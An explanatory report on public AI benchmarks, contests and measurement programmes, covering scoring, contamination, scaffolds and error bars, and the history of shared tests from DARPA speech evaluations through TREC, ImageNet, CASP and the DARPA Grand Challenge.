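# Public AI measurement and benchmark contests: driving progress, testing claims and forecasting

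## What are public AI measurements and contests, and what are they for?

Public AI measurement means testing artificial intelligence systems under open rules, with results that anyone can read. Governments, non-profit groups, universities and companies all run such tests, which range from multiple-choice science exams to playing video games and fixing real software. Most are benchmarks, contests or measurement programmes, and these three categories overlap a good deal.

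A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four answer choices, and a system's score is the share it gets right. Under the definition in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), the tasks should also represent some wider ability. This requirement is the hardest to meet, and it matters because the 198 questions are of little interest in themselves.

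A contest is a timed competition under published rules, in which the organisers rank entrants on the same task, often for a prize. A famous example is the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. Another is ARC Prize 2026, which the ARC Prize foundation ran from March to November on a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Entries to its ARC-AGI-2 track had no internet access, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that they had twelve hours on four graphics processors. Yi-Chia Chen won that track with 91.25% on puzzles that no entrant had seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

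In a measurement programme, an organisation continually tests AI systems and publishes the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started one in 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, outside groups submit either data or AI models, NIST runs the models on unreleased data, and it posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. The first tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking human genome variants and recognising public emergencies in images. The programme is still very small, and NIST launched it with results from a single model.

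A measurement is fully public when the rules are open, the results are published, and someone other than the seller runs the test. The tasks can stay secret, and often should. Many well-known scores don't meet this standard because AI companies routinely test their own models on public benchmarks and announce the results.

### Three jobs

One purpose of this testing is to speed up research. In *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Anthony Cohn writes that announcing a competition attracts researchers, partly for the kudos. The failures of one round become the targets of the next, and entrants usually have to release their code, so the losers can learn from the winner. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 contest. Cohn also warns that competitions more often produce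 small improvements than new ideas, and that they can draw a field towards problems that are easy to assess.

Another purpose is to test claims. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, argued for shared measures by analogy with cars. Without an agreed unit of horsepower, one company could advertise 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower", and buyers could not compare the engines. Shared tests also let outsiders check a seller's figures. Epoch AI, a research group, compared leading laboratories' self-reported GPQA scores with its own results and found no significant differences. However, Epoch's own scores were uncertain by several points either way, so it could have missed a small exaggeration.

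The remaining purpose is to inform forecasts and policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a topic, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time in a common format. It draws a comparison with inflation statistics, which combine thousands of prices into a number that a government can act on. The equivalent for AI is capability data, meaning published results on what AI systems can do, along with the test conditions.

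### Why a test good at one job may be poor at another

The same Ada Lovelace Institute report cites a finding by the European Commission's AI Watch project that benchmarks and competitions had driven much of the recent progress in AI. The project also found that, on their own, they did not give policymakers a suitable way to judge what AI could do, then or in the future.

This is partly because a contest rewards the best entry on one day, while a forecast needs scores on the same scale for years. Organisers want tasks that the best systems can only partly solve, so, as Cohn notes, they typically make them harder as the field advances. Harder tasks keep researchers busy, but the new scores can't be used to extend the old trend. The rise from 24.03% to 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 is meaningful because both scores come from the same benchmark. The newer ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without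 instructions, so its winning score of 72.56% can't be compared with the 91.25%.

Contest conditions matter too. Faisal reports that the best entrant scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with limited hardware, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% outside the contest with a special test setup. A sponsor who wants cheap, open methods will look at the lower figure, but a forecaster asking what AI can do at all needs the higher one and a description of the setup.

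Benchmark rankings can be reliable even when the scores are not. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reviews evidence of this from image recognition. When researchers retrained the main models of the 2010s on a deliberately different set of images, the models ranked in the same order, but their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A reliable ranking is enough for choosing a method, but claiming that a system is right 90% of the time, or forecasting when it will be, requires a reliable score. The essay adds that even rankings have become less stable for language models, because testers no longer control what data the models are trained on and often combine many tasks into one ranking.

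Every benchmark also has a limited range. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares it to an instrument that can tell systems apart only within a certain range of ability, because its tasks are all too hard for systems below that range and too easy for those above it. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart, as has happened with GPQA Diamond. As of September 2026, the top three systems in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results had scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. Anyone tracking progress over many years therefore has to link several benchmarks, or use a more open-ended scale such as the length of the tasks a system can complete.

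### How a score is produced

Behind a figure such as 70% lies a series of choices, and many of them can move it by several points.

Testers begin by choosing tasks and a scoring rule. GPQA is multiple choice, so each answer is either right or wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software, according to Epoch AI. The system writes a repair, and small test programs check whether the code now works. Essays and other open-ended answers are harder to mark, so testers often have a second AI model grade them against written criteria. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union advise checking such a grader against human judgements. They also warn that automatic marking can tempt testers to measure whatever a machine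 can mark.

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a system's training data, and it can make a system look better than it would on fresh problems. The usual defence is a hidden test set, which the tester keeps from developers until scoring. In the ARC contests, a public leaderboard gives entrants feedback, but a private set determines the winners. The public and private scores can differ. Frieder reports a public score of 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, higher than the 72.56 that won the track. Testers also need to hold back items when they adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests making these adjustments on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only from the rest.

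A score is more informative beside a human baseline, which is the score or time that people of stated skill achieve on the same tasks. The wording of a baseline matters. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that people with no prior training can solve all of the tasks, which does not mean that an ordinary person would score 100%.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives an AI model tools and runs it step by step through a task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for one model and up to 15 for another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a larger effect when GPT-5.6 could retain its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played. ARC Prize tested the later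 GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard scaffold and reported a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported a score of 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system.

The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI recommends using the same scaffold for every model when comparing them, and the leading products' own scaffolds when finding out what frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can do.

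The number of attempts is easy to overlook, but the same system can score very differently depending on how many it gets and how they are counted. Suppose a system has an even chance of solving each task on any one try, and the tries are independent. Its average score on a single try is 50%. If the tester allows four tries and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, a rule called pass@4, the score is about 94%. If all four must succeed, it is about 6%.

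In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Chance error

Even a carefully run test has some luck in it. Take a system that solves 140 of 200 tasks and so scores 70%. With a different 200 tasks of the same kind, the score would probably have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For tasks marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula, which here works out as:

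√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 64% to 76%. If a rival scores 73%, its standard error is about 3.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The rival leads by 3 points, but the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 6 points in the first system's favour to 12 in the rival's. The test therefore hasn't shown that the rival is better, or that the two are equal.

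If both systems took the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing their results task by task, because some of the chance variation in which tasks were chosen affects both and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.2 points, but a 3-point lead still falls short of the 95% threshold. For that lead to just clear the threshold, the test would need around 870 tasks with this method, or 1,740 without it.

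Real benchmarks have the same problem. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA Diamond with different instructions and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, even that spread was not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a test with a few thousand questions. The uncertainty is greater when questions are related. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in several languages, and Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error.

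All of this assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from expected accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and shows that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. The rival above solved six more of these 200 tasks, but most readers want to know whether it would do better on the next 200. The standard error does not account for contamination or a poor scaffold, which can bias a score however many tasks there are.

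### Hype and dismissal

Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence. An advertisement that the rival "beats" the first system, based on 73% against 70%, would be a minor case. An accurate figure can also contribute to hype. OpenAI's announcement highlighted GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, which ARC Prize had recorded. But EconoTimes points out that the result does not show whether the model meets the standard of economic work in OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence. Citing a score on puzzle games as proof that it does would go well beyond what the games measure.

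Public tests can also expose the opposite error, dismissing real progress, if the dismissal includes a prediction specific enough to fail. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and that its creators took this as a sign of how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. A sceptic could have predicted that the models of that year would stay near zero. That prediction would have failed in under six months, because by 3 September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's own standard scaffold. Some of the early weakness probably came from the test setup, given how much OpenAI gained from two settings, so low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones.

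## How did shared tests become the usual way to judge AI research?

Shared tests became common in AI after two fields, machine translation and speech recognition, lost their funders' confidence. Researchers in both had relied heavily on demonstrations, often with material they had picked themselves. A shared test gave funders a way to check how well the systems worked.

### Pierce's two attacks

In 1964 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up a committee to review machine translation, which they had funded for about a decade. John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, chaired it. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was about to. It cited an experiment in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Readers of raw machine output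 were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing improved the output but removed the savings. When a project at Georgetown University tried such editing in 1962, after eight years of work, the result took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

The committee also distrusted demonstrations. In 1954 Georgetown and IBM had shown a computer translating a small set of Russian sentences. The report printed twelve of the results alongside samples from four newer systems, and the older translations read better. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this was unfair, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the newer systems (two of them still prototypes) were translating text that nobody had prepared them for. The objection is sound, but it also shows how little a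 demonstration on chosen material reveals. The committee complained that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and put evaluation methods first on its list of research to support.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, though its effect can be exaggerated. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and three other university projects had ended before the report appeared. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued until 1972 and 1975, respectively.

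Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises his argument that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they already know, so a general-purpose recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce called the existing research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work and resumed it only some years later.

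Some American speech research continued after Pierce's letter. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a large speech-understanding project in the 1970s but did not renew it when it ended in 1976. The letter therefore explains only part of the funding shortage that followed.

### Money tied to a score

The researchers had also damaged their own credibility. Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that researchers would declare the problems in their last grant proposal solved, then ask for money to work on harder ones. When Church began work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues said that this and everything else in syntax had already been solved. Church compares the practice, which ended in a bust, to a pyramid scheme.

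Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by tying it to measured results. Church and Hestness believe no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

In an abstract for a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that the scheme began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". This is a participant's recollection more than twenty years later, but it fits Pierce's accusation of deceit. A sponsor who holds recordings that the contractors have not heard does not have to take a demonstration on trust. Liberman was surprised that, as a side effect, researchers began to communicate much better with one another.

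### The speech tests of March 1987

The scheme became known as the common task method. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines a common task as an open competition among researchers with a formal numerical measure and shared training data. The full procedure has five steps: publish the task and the score, share training data, withhold the test data, have a neutral body score the entries, and discuss the results together. DARPA's speech tests of March 1987 had only part of this procedure in place. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, organised the tests, and Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts company BBN took part.

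In DARPA's March 1987 benchmark tests, systems had to transcribe spoken sentences about managing naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules, down to counting "Hong Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. Entrants had to report scores for all the test sentences, so they could not leave out the ones their systems handled poorly.

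Both teams received recordings that Texas Instruments had made for training. The Bureau held back other recordings and sent out the test material in the last week of February. Systems meant to work for any speaker were tested on 100 sentences from ten people, while systems tuned to one voice were tested on 100 sentences from four people, whose other recordings were available for training. The rules barred entrants from tuning their systems by running the test material repeatedly.

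However, only the recordings were new. Both teams already had the text of all 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, and Pallett reports that some of the grammars they used had been fitted to that list.

Visitors also came to each laboratory for a live test and read 30 sentences into a microphone. The systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five sentences in the half-hour allowed and processed the rest later.

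Neutral scoring came later. In March each team could use its own scoring software, and the teams followed different conventions. BBN's system produced "San" and "Diego" as two words where the answer key had one. Carnegie Mellon's produced "CITRUS-1", apparently to mark one of several pronunciations of "citrus". The Bureau analysed both sets of results and wrote a standard scoring program in time for the next round in October, using the best features of the contractors' own programs (Pallett, 1988, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*).

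The teams presented their results at DARPA meetings and had to document their systems. At this stage, only DARPA's research community could take part in the discussion.

### Word error rate

The score that came to dominate speech recognition is the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and then counts the errors of each kind:

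word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose the speaker says "show the ships that left the port of Hong-Kong today", which counts as ten words under the 1987 rules, and the system outputs "show the ship that left port of Hong-Kong today now". The system has substituted "ship" for "ships", deleted a "the" and inserted "now", so it has made three errors in ten words, an error rate of 30%. But eight of the ten words are right, so a developer who reported only "words correct" could claim 80% rather than 70%, because that measure ignores the inserted word.

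The error rate can exceed 100% because it includes insertions. Pallett gives figures typical of October 1987. The best results had 2.5% substitutions, 2.5% insertions and 1.5% deletions, a total of 6.5%. Without a grammar to limit the possible word sequences, the figures were about 78%, 75% and 1.5%, a total of more than 150%. Anyone quoting a score from that round would have needed to say which condition it came from.

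The measure also undercounts errors when systems do badly. The alignment program picks the match with the lowest error penalty, so it counts some chance matches as correct. Pallett describes a simulation by a researcher named Hunt in which the true errors added up to about 181% of the words spoken, while the alignment program counted about 154%. The bias almost vanished for accurate systems.

### Falling error and harder tasks

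DARPA kept the ship-management task for several years so that improvements would show, then replaced it once systems had become good at it, as it did with later tasks. From about 1992, systems had to recognize speech read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes the November 1993 round, in which 11 research groups took part. Every group had to take a central test, with a vocabulary of up to 64,000 words. One version fixed the training data and the language model (the statistics of which words tend to follow which), so that any difference in score came from how well a system handled sound. Nine optional tests covered problems such as background noise, unfamiliar microphones and non-native speakers.

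Broadcast news came next. NIST's *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* (2000) reports a lowest error rate of 27% in a 1995 pilot on a radio business programme and 13.5% in the 1998 test on radio and television news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), covers results from between those two tests. Autumn 1997 figures from ISIP, a university speech research group, show that telephone conversation was much harder.

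| Material | Date | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences, about 1,000 words, with a grammar | October 1987 | about 6.5% |
| Radio business news | 1995 | 27% |
| Radio and television news | 1997 | 16.2% |
| Radio and television news | 1998 | 13.5% |
| Telephone conversations, Switchboard-II | autumn 1997 | 35.1% |
| Telephone conversations, CallHome | autumn 1997 | 53.7% |

The later rates are higher than the 1987 one because the tasks were harder. Even the 27% and 13.5% rates are not directly comparable, because the first came from a single programme and the second from a broader mix of news.

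The 1998 round also shows how much a winning score can leave out. IBM had the lowest error, but its lead over systems from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI was not statistically significant in NIST's test. The best unrestricted system took about 2,000 times the length of a recording to process it. In a separate track limited to ten times the recording's length, the lowest error was 16.1%. That was 2.6 percentage points higher, at about 200 times the speed, and for most practical purposes it was the more important result.

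By 2021, the lowest published error rate on a well-known set of telephone conversations from NIST's 2000 test was 4.3%. But most of the speakers in that set also appear in the training data, so the systems would probably make more errors on new speakers.

### Text retrieval

In 1992 NIST, with DARPA's support, applied the method to text search. The Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, gives every group the same documents and queries, and each group returns a ranked list of documents for each query. Nobody can read a whole collection for every query, so human assessors judge only documents that the groups' systems have ranked highly. Church and Hestness note that this makes it hard to estimate how many relevant documents every system missed.

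A common TREC score is mean average precision. Precision is the share of results down to a given rank that are relevant. If a system ranks a query's only two relevant documents first and fourth, its precision is 1 at the first rank and 0.5 (two out of four) at the fourth, which average to 0.75. The system's score is the mean of these averages over all queries.

One of TREC's more useful findings came from testing search and speech recognition together. In 1998 entrants ran 23 queries on about 100 hours of broadcast news. The best score was 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.512 with machine-made ones. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* reports that search quality fell only gradually as word errors rose, so a recogniser that made many mistakes could still be good enough for finding a news story, which word error rate alone could not have shown.

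TREC is also one of the few shared tests with a published estimate of its economic value. RTI International, a research institute commissioned by NIST, reported in 2010 that each dollar invested in TREC had returned between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits to researchers. It also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. The study depends heavily on what people in the field said about TREC's influence, and it had no comparable field without a TREC to check against. The return on investment is a safer claim than the one about web search, because attributing a third of a decade's progress to one programme requires far more guesswork.

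### Image recognition

The ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, did the same for recognising objects in photographs. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The organisers then tested the systems on 100,000 other photographs whose labels they kept back. A system could make five guesses for each photograph and was marked wrong if none was right.

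The lowest error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, a program that learns its own visual features through many layers of simple units. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. Part of the lead came from extra training images, but the network's error rate was still 16.4% when it used only the supplied data. With 100,000 test images, the standard error of these rates is little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so chance cannot explain a ten-point gap.

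Neural networks were decades old, but most computer vision researchers had preferred other methods. The result let them compare the approaches on a test they already accepted, and within a few years nearly all the leading entries were deep networks. By 2017 the lowest error rate was about 2.3%.

### Protein structure

The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, or CASP, has run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical units. The answers are unusually well hidden. Experimental laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have just determined, or soon will, and withhold the shapes until the predictions are in. In most cases, a system therefore could not have learned the answers beforehand. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

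The main score runs from 0 to 100. The scoring program lays the predicted shape over the real one and calculates the percentage of the protein's units that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their real positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the prediction scores 70.

In 2016 the best teams still scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, reached a median of about 59 on them in 2018, and its redesigned successor reached 87 in 2020. The successor's median across all proteins in the 2020 round was 92.4, and CASP's organisers regard about 90 as comparable with experiment. IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay from a US think tank, says that AlphaFold depended on CASP as the field's "gold-standard assessment". Because CASP had recorded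 years of slow progress, biologists could see at once how unusual the 2020 result was. AlphaFold's training data came from the Protein Data Bank rather than from CASP. This public archive held about 170,000 structures from decades of laboratory work.

### Why the method worked

A common score let researchers compare their method with a rival's without having to rebuild the rival's and run both. Shared data also let small groups enter without recording thousands of sentences themselves. Liberman suggested in a 2011 abstract that these lower barriers to entry, along with faster scientific communication, may have been the most important effects. Kubala and colleagues, several of whom worked for competing groups, report that the early speech tests led researchers around the world to adopt new techniques rapidly.

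It is harder to say how much of the progress was due to the tests. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Baker and Reddy, gives most of the credit to statistical machine learning, supported by computing power and large amounts of data. The central statistical technique, the hidden Markov model, was already in use in the 1970s, before Wayne's programme began. But the same article calls common collections of speech critical, and much of that material came from NIST and similar bodies. Liberman and Wayne themselves, in an article summarised by Interactive AI Magazine, list strong funding over many years alongside the common task method. The tests probably did more to spread good methods than to produce new ones.

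### The case against chasing a score

Cohn's warning that competitions favour small improvements over new ideas has a long history. Stephen Levinson made a similar case against speech research in the 1990s, in *Speech Recognition Technology*. He argued that machines were much further from human performance than others at the time thought, and that closing the gap would take a revolution in thinking, with more basic research and less hurry to sell products. The others expected steady gains to be enough. Church and Hestness, who favour evaluation, worry that "mindless metrics" could replace the old empty debates, with journals publishing better numbers and less explanation of why anything works.

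A score can also hold a field back when the answer key is imperfect. Church and Hestness report that human judges labelling parts of speech agree with one another about as often as systems agree with the judges. Automatic scoring cannot separate reasonable differences of opinion from mistakes that no person would make, and they say this has stalled progress on the task for decades.

Shared tests did reward a revolutionary approach when one appeared. Deep neural networks won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin under rules written before most of the field took them seriously. They also cut word error rates on a speech recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years. Levinson was right that speech recognition needed a new approach, but the existing measure was enough to show the improvement.

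This reply applies only to ideas that have already begun to win. A leaderboard doesn't help a promising method that scores badly for its first ten years, so a funder who relies on one needs other ways to support early work. Entrants also tend to neglect problems outside the main ranking. In 1993, one of the optional speech tests checked whether a system trained on the *Wall Street Journal* could handle a different newspaper. This was close to what a customer would want to know, but none of the 11 groups entered that test.

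Organisers can design tests to reduce these problems. TREC makes participants sign an agreement not to advertise their results, and its organisers stress cooperation over winning. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, point to a TREC report that grouped entries by method and showed that neural language models beat other neural networks, which beat traditional techniques. Other researchers could use that finding without knowing who had come first.

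## What did the DARPA Grand Challenge achieve?

The DARPA Grand Challenge was a series of three races for driverless vehicles. DARPA held the first two in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005, and the third, the Urban Challenge, on the streets of a disused air base in 2007. DARPA's earlier speech tests had mostly compared research groups it already funded, but for the desert races it offered the winner a cash prize and left the teams to find their own money.

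In the first race, no vehicle got farther than 7.4 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. The contest probably deserves most of the credit for that improvement. It is also often credited with the driverless taxis that now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. It did contribute to them, but how much is much harder to measure.

### Why DARPA offered a prize

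In a defence law for the 2001 fiscal year, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that the goal was unachievable and that the Defense Department should pursue other strategies, according to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015) by Chris Urmson, an engineer who worked on Carnegie Mellon University's Grand Challenge entries and later joined Google.

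The research was slow. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few clumsy prototypes. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) describes earlier off-road tests under a DARPA manager, in which vehicles treated shallow puddles and tall weeds as impassable. DARPA told Congress in its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) that only a few groups worked on the problem. Their methods needed so much computing that the vehicles often crawled. The researchers kept moving to harder terrain and expected faster computers to make the vehicles faster later.

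DARPA's first goal was speed: 15–20 miles per hour over a militarily useful distance, on a route it would mark out in advance. Congress had recently allowed the agency to award cash prizes, and DARPA first used that power on this problem, partly to reach people who would not normally work on a defence project.

### The rules

The fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours would win the whole prize, which was $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005. Each vehicle had to drive itself, and its team could not intervene after it started. DARPA staff drove behind and could stop it by radio if it became dangerous.

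In 2004, teams could not use federal money to prepare, or any government equipment that DARPA had not offered to every team. The 2005 rules allowed government-funded resources, such as software libraries, if they were available to every team, but teams still could not charge their costs to a government contract.

The course served as a hidden test set. In 2005 DARPA closed the area to teams from 29 July and gave them the exact route, on a CD, only two hours before each start. With the route supplied, vehicles did not have to work out the way to the finish. The hard part was staying on a narrow desert track at speed and avoiding obstacles the map did not show. Several successful teams added public map data and newly available aerial images to DARPA's rough map, which gave their vehicles some warning of the terrain ahead. Urmson describes this combination of maps and live sensor data as new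 at the time.

### 2004: no finishers

For the first race, DARPA received 106 applications and 86 technical papers. It invited 25 teams to a qualifying event at a California speedway, of which 21 came and 15 qualified. Two of those 15 withdrew before the race started on 13 March 2004.

Of the remaining 13 vehicles, four got no farther than the starting area. Carnegie Mellon's Hummer, Sandstorm, went farthest. Route Fifty reports that it knocked out its front fender and lost the sensors there, which left it to navigate by satellite positioning alone. It veered off the track and got stuck 7.4 miles into the 142-mile course. Another vehicle reached 6.7 miles. The two-person Digital Auto Drive team got 6.0 miles before a football-sized rock stopped its pickup truck. The Golem Group's truck stalled on a hill at 5.2 miles because the team had limited the accelerator to halfway down.

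Nobody won the prize, but DARPA called the event a success. Its director, Anthony Tether, said it didn't matter whether anyone finished because the aim was to spark interest. With the prize unclaimed and a great deal of press coverage, DARPA had a strong incentive to say this, but the next round of applications supports Tether's claim. DARPA received 195 applications for 2005, including 160 from new teams.

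### 2005: five finishers

DARPA (2006) described in a report to Congress how it selected finalists for the second contest. The permit allowed at most 25 vehicles on the route, so DARPA reduced the field in stages. At least two technical staff scored each of 136 five-minute videos. DARPA then visited 118 teams, and each vehicle made three runs on a standard course about 200 metres long, with turns and obstacles. Forty-three semi-finalists then drove a 2.5-mile course at the speedway, which included a steep hill and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Twenty-three of them completed it at least once, and DARPA chose 23 finalists.

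In the race on 8 October, Stanford University's modified Volkswagen, Stanley, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm. Driving the course at DARPA's speed limits would have taken about six hours, so Stanley could not have finished much sooner. Carnegie Mellon's other vehicle, H1ghlander, came third, and Gray, a team from a Louisiana insurance company, came fourth. The fifth finisher, a large Oshkosh truck called TerraMax, stopped overnight with its engine running and completed the route the next day, but its average speed of 10.2 miles per hour was too slow for the ten-hour limit. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

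Stanley carried five laser range finders, a colour camera, radar and six ordinary Pentium computers. A laser range finder, or lidar, measures distance by timing reflected light. Stanley's lidars worked only up to 30–40 metres ahead. Stanford's software used them to identify safe ground nearby, learned how that ground appeared in camera images, and searched the images for similar ground farther away. This let Stanley drive faster than it could with lidar alone. It also learned to recognise rough ground and slow down for it.

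Near the end, the route crossed Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow road with a sheer drop on one side. The Stanford team concluded that a path 66 centimetres farther left would have been fatal in many places, and that the satellite points alone would probably not have got Stanley through (cited in Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*).

DARPA told Congress that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cover rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. That is fair for this type of route, but no vehicle had to deal with moving traffic. DARPA had paused H1ghlander when Stanley overtook it, so Stanley passed a stationary object.

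### Did the early rounds predict the race?

DARPA checked afterwards whether its selection results matched later performance, which few contest organisers do. There was a significant correlation between a team's video score and its vehicle's performance in the final. Site-visit results correlated well with later performance, and speedway results correlated highly. According to *Robots in the Desert*, in Communications of the ACM, the top three at the speedway were H1ghlander, Stanley and Sandstorm. The same three led the final, in a different order.

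This result is useful to anyone designing a test, because a run of 200 metres costs far less than one of 132 miles. But DARPA published no figures for the strength of the correlations, and the 20 semi-finalists it eliminated never raced, so nobody knows whether any of them would have finished.

The short tests also had a limit, because a short course can put entrants in roughly the right order without showing whether any of them can do the full task. The first race had already exposed this in 2004, when eight vehicles completed the 1.4-mile qualifying course but none of them got past mile 7.4 of the race. This resembles the image-recognition benchmarks whose rankings held up when their accuracy figures did not.

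### What the races cost

DARPA reported spending about $7.8 million on the 2005 race, plus the $2 million prize. The money paid for contractors, site visits, route and wildlife surveys, tracking and communications networks, the two events, vehicle-control electronics and 30 leased pickup trucks. The list does not include pay for the roughly 100 government staff who worked on the race part-time.

Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize*, a press article from the week after the race, gives a higher DARPA estimate of $22 million, including the $2 million prize. That figure almost certainly covers both races, although Tweney presents it as the cost of "the Grand Challenge". Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) puts the cost of the first race at about $13 million, or $12 million without the unclaimed $1 million prize. Adding that $12 million to the $7.8 million and the $2 million prize for the second race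 gives $21.8 million.

The teams spent money too. Tether estimated in 2004 that DARPA was getting back four or five times its investment in free research. That would be $52–65 million, or about half a million dollars for each of the 106 applicants, most of whom never brought a vehicle to the speedway. The Red Team's $3 million appeared to be the largest budget in the race, so the estimate looks high unless Tether valued volunteers' time highly.

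Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, said its winning project cost about $500,000. That seems low for a group of about 50 people that included Volkswagen engineers, and it probably leaves out much of the donated work. The Register (2006) reported that the most successful teams relied on donated equipment and built vehicles that cost well over $1 million.

DARPA itself spent little compared with its annual budget of about $3 billion, but Thrun warned that such a bargain would not last. Sponsors had paid because the race was a rare event that would make headlines, and he did not think they would have paid for a fifth or a twenty-fifth one.

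### The Urban Challenge

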